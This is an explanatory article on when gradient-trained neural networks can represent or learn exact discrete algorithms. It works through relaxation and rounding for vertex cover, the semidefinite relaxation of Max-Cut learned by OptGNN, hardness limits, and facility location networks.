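# When gradient-trained networks can and cannot represent exact discrete algorithms

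## What counts as computing an algorithm exactly

A discrete algorithm is a fixed procedure that takes an input made of separate symbols, such as a string of digits or a map of roads, and reaches a definite answer in a finite number of steps. Long addition is one example, and the method a navigation app uses to find the shortest route is another. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. A network trained to add may get nearly every sum right and still fail on a few that nobody has tried, whereas the steps of long addition guarantee the right answer for every sum. Researchers in machine learning theory study when a network can match an algorithm on every input, and when the usual way of training produces such a network.

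An exact network is correct on every valid input, so scoring 99.99% on a test is not enough. The task defines which inputs are valid, such as every pair of ten-digit numbers or every graph with at most 50 nodes. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues for this strict standard because people expect algorithms to be general, so no single set of test questions can represent their future use. A more practical reason is that algorithms run in loops, where small errors compound from one step to the next and can ruin the whole computation, as *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) points out. If a network gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake.

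### Training by gradient descent

Training usually starts from random weights. The network computes outputs for a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far those outputs are from the right answers. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes as each weight increases slightly. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. This lowers the average loss over the training examples, and inputs outside that sample do not affect the average.

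Gradient training needs useful derivatives, which discrete operations don't provide. Take a unit that outputs 1 if its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Moving the threshold slightly almost never changes the output, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, comparing, indexing and sorting among the everyday operations with this problem. The standard solution is to substitute a soft approximation. For the threshold unit, this is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), where τ sets how gradual the rise is. As τ approaches zero, the curve approaches the hard step, and its slope again vanishes everywhere except close to the jump.

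Argmax, which picks the largest of several scores, has a similar substitute in softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. In an example from Paulus and colleagues, the scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and argmax picks the third. Their soft version gives the three positions weights of 0.004, 0.042 and 0.953, so the weighted average of the scores is 0.78 instead of the 0.8 that the hard operation returns. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) extends the same treatment to if statements, lists and dictionaries, so most of what a programmer writes has a soft counterpart.

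The straight-through estimator is a compromise that uses the hard step to compute the network's output and the slope of the soft version to compute the gradient. Paulus and colleagues point out that this can fail when the outputs of two such units are multiplied together. Each unit's gradient is then multiplied by the other's hard output, so it vanishes when that output is zero.

### Representable, learnable, provable

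Three questions about a network and an algorithm are easy to confuse. Does any setting of the weights compute the algorithm exactly? Would training find such a setting with a feasible number of examples and amount of time? Can anyone prove that a particular network's weights compute the algorithm exactly?

A network can represent an algorithm exactly if some setting of its weights gives the right output on every input. A continuous function can implement a sharp rule because the inputs are discrete, so it has to be right only at separate points and its values in between don't matter. For example, "exclusive or" is 1 when exactly one of two bits a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. The expression max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a) computes it exactly on all four inputs, using a network of two ReLU units. For any fixed input length, a large enough network could store the whole table of answers, so the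 question is interesting only for networks of reasonable size.

Proving that a network has weights that compute an algorithm shows little about whether training will find them. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) criticize much of the earlier theory for constructing such weights without addressing training. György and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, could represent the solution to some simple reasoning problems. After training, they answered perfectly on new questions drawn the same way as the training questions, but did no better than chance on questions drawn another way.

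Back de Luca and colleagues prove that gradient descent can teach networks binary addition exactly, under idealised conditions that include infinitely wide networks. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes only 40 training examples, although there are more than a million possible pairs. So few are enough because each example is a template for a local rule, such as "these two bits are both 1, so write 0 and carry 1", and the network applies these rules repeatedly. The training set therefore spells out the algorithm, which someone had to know beforehand. The theorem shows that a network can learn to execute known instructions without error, which is a much weaker result than discovering them from worked sums.

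A trained network may compute an algorithm exactly without anyone being able to prove it. A computer can test every pair of 10-bit numbers, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of 64-bit numbers, so testing can only sample them. If a network fails on one input in ten million, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss the fault 99.9% of the time. Any proof for 64-bit numbers therefore has to be based on the weights themselves. Someone who sets weights by hand normally knows why they work and can write the argument down, but training produces weights without such an explanation.

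### Relaxation and rounding: the vertex cover problem

Optimisation researchers faced the same difficulty with discrete choices long before neural networks were common, and they handled it the same way. They let the variables take intermediate values, solved the resulting easier problem (the relaxation), and converted its answer back into a discrete one (rounding). The theory of how much worse this can make the solution is much more complete than any available for networks, so a full example is useful here.

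The vertex cover problem is to find the smallest set of nodes in a graph that includes at least one end of every edge. Each node has a variable that is 1 if the node is in the set and 0 if it is not. The goal is to minimise the sum of the variables, subject to the rule that the two ends of every edge sum to at least 1. This problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the variables can instead take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a linear program (LP), in which a linear function is optimised under linear constraints. Computers can solve LPs efficiently.

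On a triangle whose nodes have values a, b and c, the constraints are a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1 and a + c ≥ 1. Adding them gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the total is at least 1.5, which is achieved by giving each node the value one half. A set of nodes can't have size 1.5, and a single node leaves the opposite edge uncovered, so the smallest discrete cover has 2 nodes.

This difference is largest for the complete graph, in which every pair of nodes shares an edge. With n nodes, the LP again assigns one half to every node, for a total of n/2. A discrete cover can leave out only one node, because any two omitted nodes would have an uncovered edge between them, so it needs n − 1 nodes. The ratio is 2 − 2/n, which approaches 2 as the graph grows.

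The integrality gap of a relaxation is the worst-case ratio between the best discrete value and the best relaxed value. For vertex cover over all graphs, it equals 2. Singh (2019) shows in *Integrality Gap of the Vertex Cover Linear Programming Relaxation* that the gap for a single graph, taking the worst case over node costs, is 2 − 2/f. Here f is the fractional chromatic number, a refinement of the number of colours needed to colour the nodes so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The gap is 1 exactly when the graph is bipartite, meaning that two colours are enough. The relaxation is then tight, so a discrete solution always attains its best value.

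Rounding the LP solution is a separate source of error. The obvious rule is to take every node whose value is at least one half. This always gives a cover, since the two ends of an edge cannot both be below one half. The cover is at most twice as large as necessary, because rounding at most doubles each value and the LP total never exceeds the best discrete total. Kashaev and Schäfer (2022), in *Round and Bipartize for Vertex Cover Approximation*, also use the fact that the corner solutions of this LP contain only the values 0, one half and 1, so only the nodes at one half need rounding. The table gives results for three graphs on which every node gets one half.

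| Graph | LP value | Best discrete cover | Cover after rounding every half up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Complete graph, 100 nodes | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| Ring of 101 nodes | 50.5 | 51 | 101 |

The complete graph has a large integrality gap, but rounding adds almost nothing to the optimal cover because nearly all the nodes belong in it. On the ring, the LP value is almost equal to the optimum, yet rounding nearly doubles the size of the cover. Kashaev and Schäfer avoid this by first putting into the cover a set of nodes whose removal leaves a bipartite graph, then solving the LP on the remainder, where it is tight. Removing one node from the ring leaves a path of 100 nodes, which needs 50 nodes to cover it, so the total is 51, the best possible.

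Rounding can give a poor solution even when the LP relaxation is tight. Covering a graph with a single edge takes one node, and the LP's optimal value is 1. But assigning one half to each endpoint also achieves this value. These equal halves give no reason to prefer either endpoint, and rounding both up selects two nodes. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves that on families of graphs with such ties, no rule that uses only the LP's values can break them, and that a learned prediction, even a noisy one, can help by doing so.

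*No Small Linear Program Approximates Vertex Cover within a Factor 2-ε* (Bazzi, Fiorini and colleagues, 2015) proves that no LP of polynomial size can guarantee a constant factor below 2. If the unproved unique games conjecture is true, guaranteeing such a factor is NP-hard by any method. This hardness would also apply to a network that came from a feasible training run, took polynomial time to evaluate and handled graphs of every size, because the network would itself be a polynomial-time method.

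The LP can also certify answers. To do this, we assign weights to the edges so that the weights meeting at any node sum to at most 1. On the triangle, we can give each edge a weight of one half, for a total of 1.5. Every edge must have an end in the cover, and each node accounts for at most 1 unit of weight, so any cover needs at least 1.5 nodes, and therefore at least 2. These weights are a certificate, which anyone can check without trusting whoever found the two-node cover. The certificate is weaker when the gap between the LP optimum and the size of the smallest cover is larger. On the complete graph with 100 nodes, edge weights certify only that a cover needs at least 50 nodes, while the smallest cover has 99.

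Certificates also let us use a network that nobody can prove correct. Li and Hai let a trained predictor propose which parts of a search a solver may skip, and a checking program accepts a proposal only if its certificate is valid. When the test problems differed from the training problems, acting on unchecked proposals lost up to 26% of the best achievable value, while using the same predictions with the check lost nothing.

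### Relaxing a solution, the rules or the program

In vertex cover, the problem is fully known and only the solution to one instance is relaxed. Semidefinite programs also relax the solution, by replacing each number with a vector. Networks relax other things too, and because all of these are called "relaxation", readers can mistakenly apply a result about one kind to another. The integrality gap of 2 is a theorem about solutions to instances of vertex cover. We can assume a similar gap for a network that relaxes something else only if someone has proved an analogous theorem.

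A linear programming (LP) relaxation loosens a problem's rules by allowing fractional answers where the original problem requires whole numbers. In structured prediction, a solver looks for the best output under scores or constraints that come from training. *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction* (Meshi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2015) studies such systems, including programs that decide which word in a sentence depends on which. Practitioners had noticed that the LPs in these systems mostly returned whole-number answers, although worst-case theory didn't guarantee it. The paper gives a reason, based on how much the best relaxed output outscores the correct output. This amount is the sum of two parts. The first is the gap, which is how much the best relaxed output outscores the best discrete one (a difference here, rather than a ratio as in vertex cover). The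 second is how much the best discrete output outscores the correct one. Training with the relaxation lowers an upper bound on the sum, and because neither part is negative, that bound also limits the gap.

Earlier experiments cited in the paper fit this account. On a yeast-data labelling task, 99.57% of instances had integral solutions after training with the relaxation, against 17.7% after training with an exact solver. The paper proves that if the relaxation is tight on some proportion of training instances, it will be tight on a similar proportion of new instances from the same source. This is a real analogue, but it concerns proportions, so individual instances can still fail. Tightness is also separate from accuracy, since training on random labels produced the same tightness but poor accuracy. The paper gives a counterexample like the earlier triangle, in which the learned score counts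 the disagreements among three bits. At most two of the three pairs can disagree, but the relaxation assigns one half to each bit and scores three.

One can also relax the program itself, so that training searches for a procedure among soft mixtures of possible procedures. In a logic gate network, each unit starts as a weighted blend of Boolean gates such as AND and OR, and keeps only its heaviest gate at the end of training. This rounding can change the function the network computes, even when every unit has 99% of its weight on one gate. Suppose each unit in a chain of 1,000 puts a weight of 0.99 on "copy the input" and 0.01 on "output 0". An input of 1 shrinks to 0.99^1000, about 0.00004, by the end of the chain, so the soft network computes something very close to "always 0". After rounding, the network copies its input exactly.

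Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that a soft network can be the best possible of its shape, with gates arbitrarily close to certain, and still round to a network that is worse than the best discrete network by a fixed amount. The number of units has to grow for this to happen. Rounding for vertex cover is guaranteed to come within a factor of 2 of the optimum, but confident gates provide no general guarantee for choosing the heaviest gate. The proof doesn't show that rounding usually fails in practice, which has to be tested by experiment.

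Finding the soft optimum is a further obstacle, which is easy to overlook in LP theory because an LP solver always finds it. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of searching for programs that fit given examples, including an LP relaxation and gradient descent on soft programs. In the simplest test, bits are arranged in a ring, one bit is known to be 0, and each neighbouring pair has an even sum. The task is to infer the other bits, which must all be 0. The LP relaxation is tight here and solves the problem. Plain gradient descent reached the answer from every random start with 4 bits, from 53% of starts with 8, from 14% with 16 and from none with 32. With 128 bits, even tuned versions always failed. Gradient descent failed because it used a different relaxation, which treats the bits as independent and has exponentially many points where the gradient vanishes.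 At each of these points, there are runs of 1s among the 0s, with a bit stuck at one half at every boundary between them.

The same comparison included a full adder, the small circuit that adds three bits. A constraint solver found one in 1.9 seconds, while 2,400 runs of gradient descent found none, and runs five times as long found three. Gradient descent succeeded more often when the soft circuit had more gates and wires than the task required. These 2016 results are for tiny circuits and should not set expectations for current methods. They still illustrate that whether a relaxation is tight is a separate question from whether gradient descent can solve a soft version of the problem.

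### The rounding margin

Rounding can introduce errors, but it can also turn a network's approximate computation into exact answers. If the right answer is always an integer and the network's output is always less than one half away from it, rounding to the nearest integer always gives the right answer. For example, a network that outputs 41.7 for 17 + 25 has the wrong real value, but it is still an exact adder after rounding if all its other outputs are also close enough. An output's rounding margin is the distance it can drift before rounding gives a different answer.

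The condition must hold for every valid input, which is the main source of difficulty. A network with an average error of 0.01 can still have an error of 0.6 on some rare pair of numbers, and that one pair makes it inexact. More precision does not always help. The halves on the triangle are the exact solution of the LP, so solving it to more decimal places does not change them. Rounding can remove noise around a correct answer, but it cannot recover a discrete choice that the relaxed solution does not determine.

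In a procedure with many steps, the timing of the rounding matters. If each step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the error reaches one half after 50 steps without rounding. Rounding after each step resets the error to zero, so the procedure can run for any number of steps.

Back de Luca and colleagues rely on this in their proof for addition, but with a cut-off of zero instead of one half, so an output above zero becomes a 1 and any other output becomes a 0. When the correct bit is 1, the matching template raises the output by a fixed amount, and each unrelated template that also sets that bit lowers it slightly. For addition, the sign stays correct as long as there are fewer than four such interfering templates, and there is never more than one. This describes the networks' average behaviour. A single trained network deviates from that average because its starting weights are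 random, so the proof averages the outputs of many separately trained networks before rounding. The number of networks required grows at most with the square of the number of bits. With high probability over the starting weights, the ensemble is correct on every input of that length. Longer numbers require training new networks.

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues extend the construction to graphs. Each node runs the same trained ensemble, and a hard step function turns its outputs into clean bits before the node sends them to its neighbours. Gradients don't need to pass through the step function, because the ensemble is trained on single instructions and the step is applied only when the finished system runs. They prove that such a system can learn to execute breadth-first search, the Bellman–Ford shortest-path method and a wide class of other graph algorithms without error. They again assume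 infinitely wide networks, a limit on the number of edges at each node and a fixed amount of memory.

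## Max-Cut: networks that learn a semidefinite relaxation

The Max-Cut problem is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible cross between them. It is NP-hard, like vertex cover, so we should not expect a network of reasonable size to find the best cut of every graph. An algorithm can still guarantee that its cut always has at least a fixed fraction of the number of edges in the best cut. Assigning each node to a group by coin toss achieves one half on average, because each edge has an even chance of crossing. No efficient method guaranteed much more until 1995, when a new method improved on this by relaxing the problem to a semidefinite program (SDP). A graph network can carry out this method.

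### From signs to vectors and back

Each node i has a number x_i, which is +1 in one group and −1 in the other. For an edge between i and j, the expression (1 − x_i x_j)/2 is 1 if the edge joins the two groups and 0 if it doesn't, so Max-Cut maximises the sum of this expression over all edges.

The relaxation replaces each sign x_i with a unit vector v_i, and each product x_i x_j with the inner product of v_i and v_j. This inner product is the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors, so an edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2. That is 0 when the vectors coincide, one half when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Any ordinary cut can be represented by vectors along a single line, with the two sides of the cut pointing in opposite directions, so the best relaxed value is at least the value of the best cut.

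The vectors make the problem easier because only their inner products matter. These form a table with a row and a column for every node. The objective is linear in the table's entries, and if the vectors can have as many dimensions as there are nodes, the average of two valid tables is also valid. A solver can therefore reach the optimum to any chosen precision in polynomial time. If the vectors have only one dimension, they are signs again and the problem is as hard as before.

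Michel Goemans and David Williamson published the rounding step in 1995. It draws a random hyperplane through the origin and splits the nodes into two groups according to which side their vectors lie on. An edge crosses between the groups with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle in degrees between its two vectors, because the hyperplane meets the plane containing those vectors in a line of random direction. The guarantee comes from comparing this probability with the edge's contribution to the SDP objective.

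| Angle between the vectors | Contribution to the SDP | Chance that the edge crosses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.250 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.878 |
| 144° | 0.905 | 0.800 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio is lowest at about 133.6°, where it is roughly 0.878. Each edge's expected contribution to the cut is therefore at least 0.878 times its contribution to the SDP value. Summing over edges, the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the SDP value, and therefore at least 0.878 times the best cut. This bound holds for any graph. Uriel Feige and Gideon Schechtman later constructed large graphs whose best cut comes arbitrarily close to 0.878 of the SDP value, so 0.878 is also the relaxation's integrality gap (written as a fraction below 1 because Max-Cut is a maximisation problem).

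A ring of five nodes comes close to this worst case. Its best cut has 4 edges, since going round a ring must switch groups an even number of times. The SDP places the five vectors in a plane with neighbours 144° apart, so each edge contributes 0.9045 and the total is about 4.52. The ratio of 4 to 4.52 is about 0.884. When a random hyperplane rounds these vectors, each edge is cut with probability 0.8, so the expected cut is exactly 4. Since no cut exceeds 4, almost every hyperplane gives a best cut.

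### Gradient descent as message passing

Suppose we solve the relaxation by gradient descent on the vectors. The only terms that involve v_i are those for the edges at node i, so the gradient for v_i is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' vectors. Each step subtracts a small multiple η of that sum and rescales the result to length 1:

v_i ← normalise(v_i − η × sum of the neighbours' vectors)

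For two nodes joined by one edge, with vectors that start at right angles and η = 0.5, the angle grows to 143° after one step and 167° after two, approaching the ideal 180°.

This update computes each node's new state from only its own state and its neighbours' states, as a layer of a message-passing network does. Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, use this to design an architecture called OptGNN. Layer t stacks the node's r-dimensional vector on top of the sum of its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the stack by a learnable r × 2r matrix M_t, and normalises the result. If M_t = [I, −ηI], where I is the identity matrix, the layer performs exactly the gradient step above. Training can also move the matrices to other values that reach a good solution in fewer steps.

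The training loss is the relaxed objective averaged over a collection of graphs, so training doesn't require the best cuts as labels. After the network outputs its vectors, the program rounds them with random hyperplanes and keeps the best cut it finds.

### What the theorem covers and what training leaves open

Yau and colleagues prove their result for all maximum constraint satisfaction problems, in which the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible and each constraint involves a bounded number of variables. In Max-Cut, each edge is a constraint requiring its ends to differ. The size Φ of an instance is the number of constraints times the number of ways to assign values to one constraint's variables, so for Max-Cut Φ is four times the number of edges. They prove that a message-passing algorithm gets within ε of the SDP's optimum, measured as a fraction of the constraints, in a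 number of steps proportional to Φ⁴/ε⁴. An OptGNN with that many layers and vectors of dimension Φ can therefore do the same with suitable weights.

For Max-Cut, this error lowers the final guarantee only slightly. The best cut always contains at least half the edges, so missing the SDP value by a fraction ε of all edges means missing at most a fraction 2ε of the best cut. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed ratio falls from 0.878 to about 0.861. But for a graph with 1,000 edges and the same ε, the formula for the number of layers gives about 2.6 × 10²² before constant factors. This is an upper bound and real networks may need far fewer, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the 8- and 16-layer networks that the researchers trained.

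A separate lemma on generalisation shows that, with enough training instances, the weights with the lowest training loss have an average loss on new instances within ε of their training loss. A number proportional to Φ⁶/ε⁴, times a factor that depends on the permitted chance of failure, is enough. The lemma does not show that training reaches these weights. Its bound applies to an average over instances from one source, so it does not guarantee the loss on any particular graph. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot explain why training succeeds in practice.

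This approach uses two gradient descents. The first adjusts the vectors for one graph. It has a convergence proof, and it works because, with enough dimensions, every stable resting point is close to the global optimum. The second adjusts the weight matrices over many graphs, and no comparable theorem covers it.

A cube shows how the extra dimensions help the first kind. Its 8 corners and 12 edges form a graph whose best cut contains all 12 edges, with the two ends of every edge in opposite groups. If the groups instead alternate around the top and bottom faces, but each top corner is in the same group as the corner below it, the cut contains the 8 horizontal edges and none of the 4 vertical ones. Moving any one corner to the other group gains one vertical edge and loses two horizontal ones. If each corner has its own independent probability of joining a group, every small change to those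 probabilities lowers the expected cut, so gradient methods stay at 8. With vectors in a plane, we can rotate the four top vectors together, which keeps the horizontal edges at full value while the value of each vertical edge rises steadily from 0 to 1. The gradient still vanishes at the starting point, which is why the algorithm in Yau and colleagues' proof adds a little random noise whenever its updates become very small.

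In *Optimizing Solution-Samplers for Combinatorial Problems*, Caramanis, Fotakis and colleagues (2023) prove that the independent-probability version of Max-Cut has highly suboptimal traps in general. They also construct a family of solution generators for Max-Cut that has polynomially many parameters, can come close to the optimum and has no such traps. However, drawing a cut from the trained generator may still take exponential time. They think such a guarantee "most likely cannot exist" for neural networks that generate solutions efficiently, since training neural networks is computationally intractable in the worst case.

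### How the trained networks perform

The evidence about training is therefore experimental. For Max-Cut, Yau and colleagues used vectors of only 4 to 32 numbers, although optimising the relaxation exactly in few dimensions is NP-hard. They compared the rounded cuts with those that Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, found in 8 seconds. On the worst of 20 datasets, the network's average score was 1.1% lower than Gurobi's. The network took 9 to 225 milliseconds per graph.

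Those scores cannot be plain counts of crossing edges, because the network averages 1,166 and Gurobi 1,180 in that worst dataset, where the graphs have at most 1,000 edges. An added constant of half the number of edges would explain the figures, and would put the network's shortfall in crossing edges closer to 2%. The greedy baseline scores 690 on the same graphs, apparently without the constant, so it looks much weaker than it is.

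On a standard set of Max-Cut benchmarks, OptGNN found larger cuts than the Goemans–Williamson algorithm but smaller ones than ANYCSP, a graph network that learns to search. The Max-3-SAT results show the contribution of training more clearly. Each constraint in this problem is an "or" of three variables or their negations, and the test formulas had 100 variables. With 400 constraints, OptGNN left 4.5 unsatisfied on average and took 0.01 seconds. Training improved on ordinary gradient descent on the same relaxed loss, which left 6.9 unsatisfied even with ten times as many hyperplanes for the rounding, and took 6.8 seconds. But the relaxation was not the best starting point for these formulas, since WalkSAT, a classic local search that repeatedly flips variables, left 0.9 unsatisfied, also in 0.01 seconds.

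### Bounds on the best cut

A cut's size is easy to check, but it does not show how much larger another cut could be. OptGNN's vectors also provide an upper bound on the size of any cut, which serves as a certificate just as the edge weights did for vertex cover.

Let A be the graph's adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and 0 elsewhere. Let m be the number of edges and n the number of nodes. The size of a cut with signs x is m/2 − xᵀAx/4. Now choose any numbers λ_1, …, λ_n, add them to the diagonal of A, and call the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix μ. For any signs x, this matrix gives xᵀAx + (λ_1 + … + λ_n) ≥ nμ. It follows that

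every cut has at most m/2 + (λ_1 + … + λ_n − nμ)/4 edges.

For the ring of five nodes, setting every λ to zero gives μ ≈ −1.618 and a bound of about 4.52. The same steps also bound the SDP value, so the arrangement at 144° is optimal. Since the number of edges in a cut is a whole number, no cut of the ring can have more than 4 edges.

The bound is valid for every choice of λ, but a bad choice makes it too loose to be useful. At the SDP's optimum, the sum of a node's neighbouring vectors points directly away from the node's own vector, and the length of that sum is the ideal λ. Yau and colleagues therefore compute the λs from the lengths of these sums in the network's output, so poor training would weaken the bound without making it invalid. On random graphs with 100 nodes, their bounds were about 20 higher than the SDP solver's, and took 0.02 seconds to produce instead of 0.5.

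### Why training cannot beat the ratio on every graph

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns constraints on pairs of variables where each value of one variable permits exactly one value of the other. Max-Cut is an example with two values. If all the constraints can hold together, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. But Khot conjectured that, for some fixed number of values, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where nearly all the constraints can hold together from instances where hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question in the study of computational difficulty.

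In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed that for every maximum constraint satisfaction problem, a rounding method achieves an approximation ratio equal to the integrality gap of a standard SDP. He also showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method achieves a better ratio on all instances unless P = NP. For Max-Cut, this ratio is the Goemans–Williamson 0.878.

The conjecture is now a theorem, proved by an unreleased model and published by OpenAI on 6 October 2026 among 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof converts instances of 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into unique games in polynomial time. The collection also includes a direct proof, independent of the conjecture, that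 guaranteeing any ratio above 0.878 for Max-Cut is NP-hard even on simple unweighted graphs. Another paper in the collection proves directly that approximating vertex cover within any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard, so the hardness result in the discussion of vertex cover no longer depends on the conjecture.

As with vertex cover, the hardness also applies to networks that take polynomial time to train and evaluate. Training usually involves random choices, so strictly we must also assume that randomness does not make NP-hard problems easy. The hardness also applies to a single finite list of weights that works for graphs of every size, however long it took to find, because a programmer could write the list into an ordinary program.

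The remaining possibility is a separate set of fixed weights for each graph size, found by unlimited computation. Using such weights would be fast even if no fast method could produce them. Complexity theorists call such a family non-uniform, and the assumption that P differs from NP does not rule it out. Ruling it out requires the stronger assumption that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-size circuits, which most complexity theorists also believe. A family of small networks that beat 0.878 on every graph would give small circuits for 3SAT, because the hardness proof converts each formula into a graph.

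These results concern the worst graph of each size. When a graph has a cut containing every edge, the SDP value equals the best cut, and rounding an exact solution loses nothing. On other graphs, a ratio of 0.878 is unimpressive. In a random graph with 450 nodes where each pair has a 15% chance of sharing an edge, the best cut contains only about 59% of the edges, so assigning each node to a side by coin toss achieves about 85% of the optimum. Networks that come within a few per cent of the best cut on such graphs don't contradict the hardness theorem, and their success isn't evidence of a better ratio on all graphs.

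### Graphs that look the same to a network

A ring of six nodes and a graph of two separate triangles both have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. The best cut of the ring has 6 edges, while the best cut of the triangles has 4, because each triangle contributes at most 2.

Suppose a message-passing network gives all the nodes identical starting features. In each layer, every node combines its own state with two identical neighbouring states, so all twelve nodes across the two graphs still share the same state. The network therefore cannot output different best cuts for the two graphs, whatever its weights and depth. It also cannot find a good cut of either graph, because rounding identical states puts all the nodes in one group.

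The linear programming (LP) relaxation of a different problem, graph isomorphism, fails on the same pair. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one produces the other. If their adjacency matrices are A and B, some permutation matrix P, with a single 1 in each row and column, must satisfy AP = PB. In the LP relaxation, P can contain any non-negative numbers, provided that every row and column sums to 1. For the ring and the triangles, setting every entry of P to 1/6 satisfies the equation, because each node has two neighbours and so every entry of AP and PB is 2/6. The relaxation therefore has a solution, called a fractional isomorphism, even though the graphs are not isomorphic.

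Gottfried Tinhofer proved in the 1980s that the two failures always occur together. The LP has a solution exactly when colour refinement cannot separate the graphs. Colour refinement starts with all nodes the same colour and repeatedly recolours each one according to the colours of its neighbours. Message passing from identical features can separate only graphs that colour refinement separates, so the network also fails on every pair of graphs that the LP cannot separate.

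The Max-Cut SDP does not share this weakness. Its value is 6 for the ring and 4.5 for the triangles, where the three vectors in each triangle sit 120° apart. The obstacle is starting with identical vectors, because a gradient step with a small η leaves them equal, even on a single edge. Random starting vectors avoid this problem, and the convergence proof for OptGNN starts from them.

The trained networks also begin with random vectors, sometimes together with features computed from the graph, such as the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node. On a triangle, a three-step walk returns with probability 1/4, and on the six-node ring it never does. This feature distinguishes the two graphs but has the same value at every node within each, so the random vectors have to determine which nodes go in which group. The answer therefore depends on the random draw, but this matters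 little for Max-Cut because a program can run the network many times and keep the largest cut. In their main scoring, Yau and colleagues used one random start per graph and 1,000 hyperplanes.

### A network that starts with a guarantee

Researchers hope that networks like OptGNN can start with an algorithm's guarantee and then adapt to the graphs that occur in practice. *Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks* (Qian, Morris and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same goal on another NP-hard problem. Given a set of points and the distances between them, the task is to choose which points become facilities. The aim is to minimise the number of facilities plus the sum of the distances from each other point to its nearest facility.

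Their network imitates a randomised algorithm that first computes a radius for each point. The radius is the value of r for which r − d, summed over all points at distance d less than r (including the point itself), equals 1. An isolated point has radius 1, and each of ten points in the same place has radius 1/10, so the radius estimates a point's share of a facility. The algorithm opens a facility at each point independently, with probability proportional to the point's radius times ln n, where n is the number of points. It then opens a facility at every point that has none at a distance below 1. A few layers of ReLU units can estimate the radius to any chosen precision, so some choice of weights keeps the network's expected cost within a factor proportional to ln n of the optimum on every instance with n points.

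Qian and colleagues trained their network on an exact formula for the expected cost of the facilities that the algorithm opens. The formula is a smooth function of the opening probabilities, so training can directly lower the cost of discrete solutions. OptGNN's loss is instead the value of the relaxed vectors, and rounding can lose up to 12% of it. In *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints*, Karalias, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) connect the loss to discrete solutions more generally. They split the network's output into a weighted mixture of valid discrete solutions and train on the mixture's average value. The best solution in the mixture is at least as good as that average, so choosing it when rounding never gives a worse result than the value used in training.

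Symmetry limits the facility network too. When n points lie almost on top of one another, all equally far apart, one facility is enough, at a cost of about 1. But a deterministic network gives every point the same opening probability. If that probability is too low, there is a serious risk that no facility opens and all n points open their own, and if it is too high, many open at once. The best compromise costs about ln n + 1, or roughly 8 for 1,000 points. Qian and colleagues prove that every deterministic message-passing network that opens facilities independently must cost at least (ln n)/2 times the optimum on some instances. A recursive version avoids this bound by opening a few facilities at random, assigning nearby points to them and repeating on the rest. Each round uses the random choices of the earlier ones, and the expected cost stays within a constant factor of the optimum.

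In tests on artificial maps of 1,000 points, the trained network's cost was 1.002 to 1.009 times the optimum, compared with 1.020 to 1.166 times for the untrained algorithm. A network trained on two-dimensional maps of 1,000 points still had a cost of only 1.012 times the optimum on maps of 10,000 points. On road networks from four cities, an exact solver did not finish within 24 hours, and the trained network found the lowest-cost solutions of any method tested. For Paris, its cost was 36,689, against 46,201 for the recursive algorithm.

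The guarantee applies to the initial weights and may not hold after training. When Qian and colleagues kept the number of points at 1,000 but raised the average number of neighbours to 17, the ratio rose from 1.009 to 1.124. Training on a mixture of densities lowered it to between 1.006 and 1.020, even on maps denser than any in the training set. They also prove that for each instance size there is a finite training set, labelled with the correct opening probabilities, on which a low enough loss ensures the network is nearly right on all instances of that size. As with OptGNN, no theorem shows that gradient descent reaches such a loss. Anyone who needs the guarantee after training can also run the original algorithm and keep the better of the two solutions.

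## Shortest paths: a relaxation with no gap

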